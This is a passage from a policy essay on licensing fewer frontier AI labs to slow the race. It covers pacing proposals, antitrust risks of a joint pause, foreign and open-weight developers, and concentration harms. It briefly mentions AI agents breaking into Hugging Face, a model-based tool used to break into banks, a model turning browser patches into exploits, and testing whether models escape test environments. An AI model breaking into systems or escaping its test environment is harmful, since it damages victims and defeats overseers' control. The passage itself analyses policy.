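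In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Six months after Anthropic called for a pause mechanism, the labs had jointly committed to audits and regular meetings, but a shared speed limit was still a proposal.

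### What held agreement back

The number of firms seems the weakest explanation for the lack of a commitment on speed. The same six companies agreed to audits, so a group of that size could agree on something. The best reply is that accepting audits requires much less sacrifice than slowing down, and a larger group may fail to agree only when the sacrifice is large. OpenAI and Anthropic also couldn't simply have made a pact between themselves, because Google was close behind. Both points have some force, but nobody has seen how the same labs would behave if there were only two of them.

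Verification was a bigger obstacle. The July signatories named missing tools as the problem, and a lab can't safely slow down if it can't tell what its rivals are training. But part of the solution was available quickly. Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators and was working with them by November. Other labs could have done the same without waiting for agreement on anything else. Checking a speed limit would be harder than checking a safety procedure, especially when AI does much of the research.

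The labs also had reasons to distrust one another's motives. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused tech companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, by contrast, the leader eventually waits while the follower catches up. A lab in second place might reasonably suspect that Amodei's version would keep it in second place.

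Anthropic argues that it can pull the industry towards better safety practices by being a leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also pushes other companies to go faster.

The size of the prize probably mattered most. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If falling behind lowered a company's chance of reaching a $2 trillion valuation by one percentage point, it would cost the owners an expected $20 billion. Safety counted too, since Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although such a delay doesn't give a rival the lead in research.

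A large prize for leading the race and poor verification make each other worse. When a lead is worth more, a shorter period of secret work is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Licensing fewer labs would do little about either problem and might increase the prize, because each remaining lab could expect a bigger share of the market. Embedded evaluators would address the secrecy, and a government could require them as a condition of every licence, however many it issued.

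The government could also have imposed the speed limit that the labs left out. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join it. The labs could have tried to agree on a limit without the government's backing, but in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. An agreement between competitors also carries a legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from cooperation that clearly improves safety, and Amodei expects some forms of pacing to need government support because they are legally difficult.

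## Antitrust law and restraint required by a licence

In the repeated pricing game, two firms can keep prices high more easily than five can. If licensing left two or three labs that could easily agree to slow down, they could also easily agree to charge more. Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, and it may also forbid them from agreeing to slow down.

### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

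Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se* (in themselves), and courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, a restriction of output, because competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

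Suppose three labs each release two models a year and spend $1.5 billion on training each one. If they agree to release only one a year, each lab saves $1.5 billion a year and loses few customers, because no rival sells a newer model. Labs that cared nothing about safety might also want this agreement, so a court can't easily tell whether the motive was safety or profit.

A court might still apply the rule of reason to a pause. In a longer 2025 paper, Felstead notes that judges sometimes do so when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when a product couldn't exist without cooperation, as with sports teams that have to agree on the rules of the game. A pause in AI development is unfamiliar, but a lab's lawyers couldn't be sure how a court would rule before the lab joined one.

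### Three ways to pause

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and other labs would stop work on similar models. The labs would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of this scheme.

If each lab pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure but without promising the others anything, the antitrust risk is low because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors' similar behaviour isn't enough by itself to show a conspiracy. But any lab can resume whenever it likes, so the others have little reason to rely on the pause.

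**A shared auditor triggers the pause.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells the labs when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective. But one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. Separate contracts don't rule out a conspiracy either. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, each with its own Apple contract.

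**The labs sign a pausing agreement.** They commit to outside testing, to telling one another about failures and to stopping together. A court would be most likely to treat this version as illegal per se.

A pause that labs could rely on needs firm commitments, notice of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. The same measures would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can restrain themselves more easily when they can see each other's hidden models, but records of those inspections could become evidence in court.

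Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, even without a signed pact. They filed the case in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies reached the agreement largely on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide. The claim looks weak if public statements are the main evidence, since those statements set no limit on any company's speed. A written pact would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

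### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle to defending a pause on safety grounds is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the argument "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, in which Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

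The labs' argument has the same structure, except that they blame competition over speed instead of price. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the labs. A badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the scale of the harm is the stronger distinction. No court has decided whether that justifies more lenient treatment.

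The defence is controversial among specialists too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one anonymous member of a panel of antitrust experts argued that the engineers' case may bar courts from even weighing safety against lost competition, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do so.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a pause cost 40 million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, their losses would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the labs. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against a pause that a court would probably uphold.

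### What a licence changes

If a statute required every lab to stop at a certain threshold, each lab would have to stop even if it had never spoken to its rivals. Felstead calls compliance with a binding legal mandate "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Congress can also decide that safety matters more than competition in a particular industry, a judgement the Supreme Court declined to make for the engineers.

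The labs can lawfully campaign together for such a statute, even if they might not be allowed to agree privately on the speed limit it would set. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The California plaintiffs say they don't object to the labs asking Congress for a limit. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would take this route.

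Encouragement from officials doesn't give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it. The ruling matters for the White House Accord, whose text suggests only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A court seems unlikely to object to the accord's audits. But if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, the president's signature probably wouldn't protect them.

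A licence condition also has to be specific. If it only required labs to develop AI at a responsible pace, they would have to work out what that meant, and doing so together could bring them back under Section 1. Anthropic has said that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A licence would have to settle those points and several others.

| Question | If the licence answers it | If the labs have to answer it together |
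|---|---|---|
| Who must slow down? | Every developer training a model above 10²⁶ operations | The labs choose whom to include |
| What must they limit? | Capability research, to 10% of computing power | The labs negotiate a pace |
| What triggers a pause? | A model fails a test that the regulator has chosen | The labs decide that a model is too dangerous |
| When can work resume? | The regulator certifies the new safeguards | The labs vote |
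| Who checks? | Inspectors who report only to the regulator | The labs inspect one another |
| What happens to a cheat? | The regulator fines it or suspends its licence | The other labs punish it |

Since any speed limit will need revising, the statute can give that power to the regulator instead of the labs.

Antitrust law weakens the argument that fewer labs would make restraint easier. Having only two or three labs makes a private agreement between them easier to keep, but it doesn't make the agreement legal. If the government imposes the limit, the labs don't have to agree. Fewer labs might still be easier to inspect, but that is a much weaker reason for excluding a competitor.

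A state licence would protect labs from antitrust law less reliably than a federal one. States can replace competition with regulation only if they have a clear policy of doing so and actively supervise any private firms involved. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no antitrust immunity because the state wasn't supervising it. A state AI board run by engineers from the licensed labs could lack immunity for the same reason.

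Congress could instead let a regulator approve agreements written by the labs. Airline law once worked this way. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board approved an agreement among American, TWA and United to cut flights on several cross-country routes, and the approval protected the airlines from antitrust claims. Labs understand their technology better than officials do, so they might draft a more workable limit, but they could also draft one that protected their profits.

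### Standards that licensees write themselves

Even a detailed licence would probably rely on technical standards, such as one for checking whether a model can escape its test environment. The labs have much of the expertise, so a regulator may ask them to help write these standards. The labs could then choose tests that favour their own methods or that a newcomer can't afford.

In 1980 a private fire-safety association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopt that code as law. Steel conduit makers, who said plastic was unsafe, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that packing the vote was not lobbying protected from antitrust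 liability.

Labs would face less antitrust risk if they only advised the regulator and it made the decisions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also helps with joint safety work. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the act would cover labs that jointly designed safety tests or exchanged technical benchmarks, but not labs that agreed to a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict supply. The act also covers standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them, so an AI standards body could have more protection than the labs on its committees.

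Exchanging information carries a separate risk, because a lab that shows a rival an unreleased model may reveal when it plans to launch and what it might charge. If both labs reported to an inspector instead, the regulator could check for dangers without either lab learning the other's plans.

### Guidance from Washington and the position in Europe

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They opened a public inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). Several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI labs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July. In mid-November, most of the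 Chamber's panel still hoped for guidance on AI.

New guidelines could explain when the agencies would assess a pause under the rule of reason, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could change them. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing and sharing information, but much less certain for slowing down.

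European law is no more lenient towards a private pause. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have protected the public, labs would be holding back one that might endanger it, but their agreement would still limit technical development.

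The EU treaty exempts agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that they go no further than necessary and don't eliminate competition. A pause by all the leading labs would be hard to reconcile with the last condition. Felstead notes that the 2023 regulation on joint research is favourable to competitors who pool complementary skills. However, it covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, and it doesn't protect agreements to limit output.

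In Europe, too, a binding legal duty can exempt conduct from antitrust law. The EU's top court held in 1997 that Article 101 doesn't apply to conduct that national law requires, but does apply when the law leaves companies room to compete. A lab that tests its models as the AI Act requires is therefore meeting its own obligation. The act doesn't require labs to pause together, so they couldn't cite it to justify an agreement to pause.

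### The case against a general exemption

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover a promise to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

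Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, raised the objection most relevant to licensing, though he said he was giving a personal opinion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quoted him as saying that companies asking for regulation were "asking for barriers to entry", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption. If established firms agree to raise prices or stop improving their products, a newcomer can normally win their customers. A licence makes it harder for that newcomer to enter, so an exemption would do more damage in a licensed industry than in an open one.

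Others doubt the labs' motives. Senator Josh Hawley, who had himself proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Almost nobody on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that changes in technology could make an exemption obsolete, and said guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute.

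The best argument for some protection is that fear of lawsuits may stop labs from warning one another about dangers. Felstead, who also opposes a general exemption, supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would protect labs when they share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The bill copies an exemption that Congress gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. The institute has also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop any anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. Felstead suggests a separate change to the joint research act to cover pauses, limited to specific dangers and to agreements that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

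## Developers outside the licence

An American licence could make several rival labs slow down together without any of them having to trust the others. It would not bind a lab in Beijing, a company that moved its training abroad or hid it, or somebody who downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it. The government has some power over all of these outsiders, but much more over some than others.

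| Outsider | Chips | Cloud providers | Market access | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab | Export controls slow it down | American providers can refuse it; its own country's won't | Can close the American market only | Rarely reach people who stay abroad |
| Company that relocates or hides | Controls can cover its new host country | Can report large training runs, unless the company owns its machines | Strong, if it needs American customers | Reach owners and staff in America, and citizens abroad if the law says so |
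| User who modifies an open-weight model | Little effect, because the user needs few chips | Can refuse known models, but renamed copies are hard to spot | Can stop businesses from using a model openly | Reach known businesses, but few anonymous hackers |

### How close the foreign labs are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

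Raschka's figure of three months may understate how far behind the Chinese labs are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's figure gives about six months, close to Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity. But private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

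The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This probably slows Chinese labs, but it hasn't stopped them from building very large models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. A lab with Chinese chips, data centres and customers could also survive losing access to American cloud services and customers. Holding back one lab might not achieve much either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

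### Companies that move or hide

A lab that moved abroad to escape the licence would need computing power to train its models, and countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The lab would probably still want American customers, so it would still need a release permit if the United States required one for every model sold there. Congress can also restrict individuals. Since October 2022, American citizens, including those living abroad, have needed a government licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule could stop Americans from working for unlicensed labs, though foreign researchers could leave the country and ignore it.

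The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that developers who hide are the harder problem. Malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training a model of a given ability became cheaper, it would have to watch ever smaller data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

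Their main example was Falcon, then one of the best open models, which was trained on 384 chips in 60 days. They put the cost below $1 million, but the hourly prices they quoted give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their estimate is therefore right only if the chips were rented near the low end of those prices, though their argument holds even at the higher cost.

The cost of training a model of a given ability has been falling. DeepSeek V3 surpassed GPT-4 within 21 months of GPT-4's release, and its final training run cost about a twentieth as much. If costs keep halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10 million in about four and a half years.

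The cost of building a leading model has risen instead, to perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5. At $2 an hour for each chip, that pays for more than 200,000 chips running for 100 days. A company would struggle to hide computing on that scale from its chip supplier or grid operator. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is therefore strong against a licence meant to keep a particular dangerous ability scarce for good. It is much weaker against one meant to slow the leaders, because a developer several years behind may be dangerous but isn't winning a race to AGI.

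Developers could avoid a computing threshold by starting from an open-weight model. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by extending its *post-training*, the later stage that improves a model's skills and behaviour. An American company could likewise download a strong base model and improve it with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own. The law could also count the original developer's operations, but then many businesses that only adapt a model for customer service might need a frontier licence.

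### Models that anyone can download

Once a lab has published a model's parameters, it can't take them back. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. A licence could bar American labs from publishing dangerous models, but Chinese labs would go on publishing theirs.

In its joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The committees also cited public reports that an attacker had used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks this autumn. An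 American licence would not have stopped those break-ins.

The biggest models are still hard to run. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small company can rent those, but most hobbyists have to wait for smaller models. They may not have to wait long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer chips caught up with the frontier within a year.

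Large American companies already rely on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so a ban on payments would not have stopped them from using the models. A ban on use could work against firms this large, but the committees pointed out that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model until its origin is hard to trace.

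Airbnb and DoorDash aren't frontier developers and wouldn't need a frontier licence. But if licensing made American models later or more expensive, more companies would presumably switch to Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also called for a national effort to build American models that companies can download. By September Congress was advancing a bill to promote such models, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). The bill conflicts with a plan to have fewer developers, because it encourages more American companies to build strong models and give them away.

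Keeping Chinese models out would also weaken security. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic who thinks attackers benefit more than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

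### The objection that China won't wait

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against slowing AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote similar statements from both parties. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything else.

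Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that a country controlling it alone would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. It also assumes that a nation's security depends on which country gets this advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will. In their illustration, the outcome is worth 3 to each of two countries if both hold back and 2 to each if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 4 to that country and 0 to the other. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the two-firm example that began the case for licensing.

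Bessent was rejecting a pause, so his objection would not apply to a licence that left two American labs running at full speed. But supporters of having fewer labs hope the remaining ones will slow down, which is what he fears.

### What a lead is for

One reply is that a country can use its lead to work on safety. If the United States is six months ahead, it can slow down by nearly six months and still arrive first. A rough interpolation of Gan's figures suggests that six months of shared delay would lower his probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 61 per cent. But AISI points out that the lag behind closed models gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities appear without the same safeguards. If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs didn't, defenders would have less time to prepare.

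Arbel and Tokson answer that leads in AI are short anyway, because knowledge spreads between labs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Labs also learn directly from each other's products. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

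If Chinese labs follow American ones this closely, speeding up or slowing down American labs partly does the same to Chinese ones. This helps the case for licensing, but it also weakens the first reply, because a lead that shrinks can't be saved for when safety work needs it most. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that self-improving AI could be an exception, turning a small lead into a large one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so their argument depends heavily on that expectation.

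Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a likely winner should not want to race. For example, racing leaves less time to prevent AI from taking over or to stop whoever controls AGI from misusing it. It might also provoke a preventive war by a country afraid of losing the race. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one does not rule out the others.

Their payoffs show how much this could change if racing brings the country that races an extra *x* in expected harm. If its rival holds back, racing brings 4 − *x* instead of 3, so holding back is better once *x* exceeds 1. If its rival races, racing brings 2 − *x* instead of 0 and remains better until *x* exceeds 2. When *x* is between 1 and 2, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, so Bessent's argument depends entirely on his prediction that China won't pause. The numbers are only illustrative.

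Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think that cooperation or deterrence can change what the opponent does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a compatible result with a two-country model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

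There is little evidence about what Chinese labs would do if American ones slowed down. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks for safety tests and security work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay shows some caution about a release, but it isn't evidence that Zhipu would slow its research. American policy could also affect what Chinese labs do. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and speeds up in response.

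### If the West had only one project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case of fewer developers, in which a single project does all Western work on AGI. Rivalry between Western companies would end, although teams inside the project might still race one another. The safety gain would depend on the alternative. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and competing companies have reasons to expose each other's failures and publish safety research. Forethought therefore expects less domestic racing, but perhaps not a lot less.

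A single Western project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling all the chips would speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to slow down or pause later, at the dangerous moment. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. If it were set up to beat China, it might also be politically harder to stop, however large its lead.

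China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the Western project's model, or trying to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. One project should be easier to protect than several, but it would also be a more tempting target.

Suppose three equal American labs merge. With the diminishing returns in Gan's model, pooling their chips would make research about 70 per cent faster than at one lab. If bureaucracy then cut that speed by a quarter, the merged project would be about 28 per cent faster than one lab. If China's pace stayed the same, the American lead would grow by more than three months in a year. If China also merged two equal labs and lost no speed to bureaucracy, it would become 40 per cent faster, and the American lead would shrink by more than a month in a year.

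Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising AI development would intensify the race with China and would probably do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. A licence that left two or three labs would be a milder form of centralisation. It might provoke China less than a national project would, but it would pool chips only if the remaining labs took over those of the labs that closed.

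### When fewer American labs would still slow the race

The total slowdown has to be short enough to keep American labs ahead of Chinese ones. Let *L* be the American lead in months and *c* the share of each month of American delay that Chinese labs also lose because they have less to copy. American labs can then delay by *L*/(1 − *c*) months before Chinese labs catch up. With a six-month lead, they can delay by six months if *c* is zero and twelve if *c* is one half. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted American industry, which would fit the second case.

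In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lengthened the takeoff by almost ten months. With a six-month lead, the United States would stay ahead despite that delay only if *c* were about 0.4 or more. Nobody has measured *c*, and it might fall as Chinese labs made more discoveries of their own. A crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lead but also make Chinese progress less dependent on American labs.

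The full reduction in risk also requires the remaining American labs to regard Chinese labs as too far behind to win. If one Chinese lab competed on equal terms, closing one of three American labs would reduce the field from four to three, and Gan's probability of catastrophe would fall by 6 percentage points instead of 22. With two such Chinese labs, the field would go from five to four and the risk wouldn't fall at all. Chinese labs are three to seven months behind, so they are probably somewhere between equal competitors and labs with no chance of winning.

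Security matters at least as much, because a thief who copied the leading model's parameters could erase most of the lead. Licence conditions could require strong protection at every lab, however many there were. Other countries would also have to refuse to host labs that left to avoid the rules. In August the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). That might keep labs from moving to some countries, but those that sided with Beijing would be unlikely to enforce an American licence.

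An agreement with China would relax all these limits, because neither country would have to limit its slowdown to the size of its lead. Without an agreement, the government needs to be able to change course if the lead shrinks. It could loosen a limit on the speed of development within weeks, but it could not quickly reopen a lab it had closed two years earlier, because the staff and chips would have gone elsewhere.

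## What is lost when there are fewer developers

Even if a licence leaves fewer labs, those labs race less, and foreign rivals don't undo the gain, the fourth premise could still fail because concentration causes harms. A later government could reverse some of them, such as high prices, but it might not be able to take back control of very powerful AI from a few companies or officials.

### Prices and dependence on a few suppliers

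A lab with fewer competitors can supply less and charge more. In a standard economic model, each lab decides how much to supply, given what the others supply. Suppose a unit of AI work costs a lab 20 to supply, and buyers would take 120 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each 1 added to the price.

| Labs | Price | Units bought | Profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| 3 | 45 | 75 | 625 |
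| 2 | 53 | 67 | 1,111 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 2,500 |

Going from four labs to two raises the price of AI by a third and cuts its use by a sixth. The buyers who drop out are those with the least to spend, which could include schools and small firms.

Actual prices might rise much less than this, because customers can also use open-weight models that are some months behind, so a licensed lab could charge only for its newer model's advantage over them. If the government banned foreign open-weight models to stop them undermining the licence, it would remove that limit on prices, so the ban would support the third premise but weaken the fourth.

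Observers disagree about how easily customers can switch between labs. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs. The technology writer Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that the labs can't lock customers in and so would like to get rid of the competition. He thinks the biggest AI companies lose money on every new customer, and lose more with each generation of models. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), Doctorow adds that the largest American companies would love to stop competing with one another and be protected from China, and that talk of dangerous AI might get them both.

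Doctorow's account of the finances may be out of date for at least one lab. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in its latest quarter and made an operating profit, though the profit is an adjusted figure that may leave out some costs. Even if Doctorow is right about the labs' motives, a slowdown that saves them money would still slow AI development. It might last longer because each lab would have a selfish reason to keep to it, although customers would still pay for it.

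Goldstein and Salib defend a little market power, pointing out that the AI industry is highly innovative even though it has only a few firms. Higher profits might also make labs more careful, just as a valuable charter can make a bank more careful, provided that labs can earn those profits without having to win the race.

Dependence on a few suppliers can hurt customers even when prices stay low. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government has since been assessing how losing American frontier models would affect its economy and security. The government worries that even a short delay could lower productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. OpenAI limited its newest model in the same month. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been the only American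 labs, customers would have had no other American supplier.

Britain is responding with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for its own AI industry. If other countries did the same, an American policy of having fewer labs would lead to new labs abroad that the licence would not cover.

### Helping to write the test

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because lawmakers who are worried about AI but don't understand it ask the people who do, and many of those people work for the labs. The R Street Institute calls this a textbook case, in which officials turn to "the very firms they aim to regulate". A lab asked to design a safety test will tend to think of the dangers it already looks for and the methods it already uses.

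Having fewer labs probably makes regulatory capture easier. Suppose a weaker test would save the industry $1 billion a year. If there were two equal labs, each would gain $500 million and have a strong reason to lobby for the test. With ten, each would gain $100 million and might leave the lobbying to the others. Some of the ten would also use methods that the test didn't suit, and they would complain.

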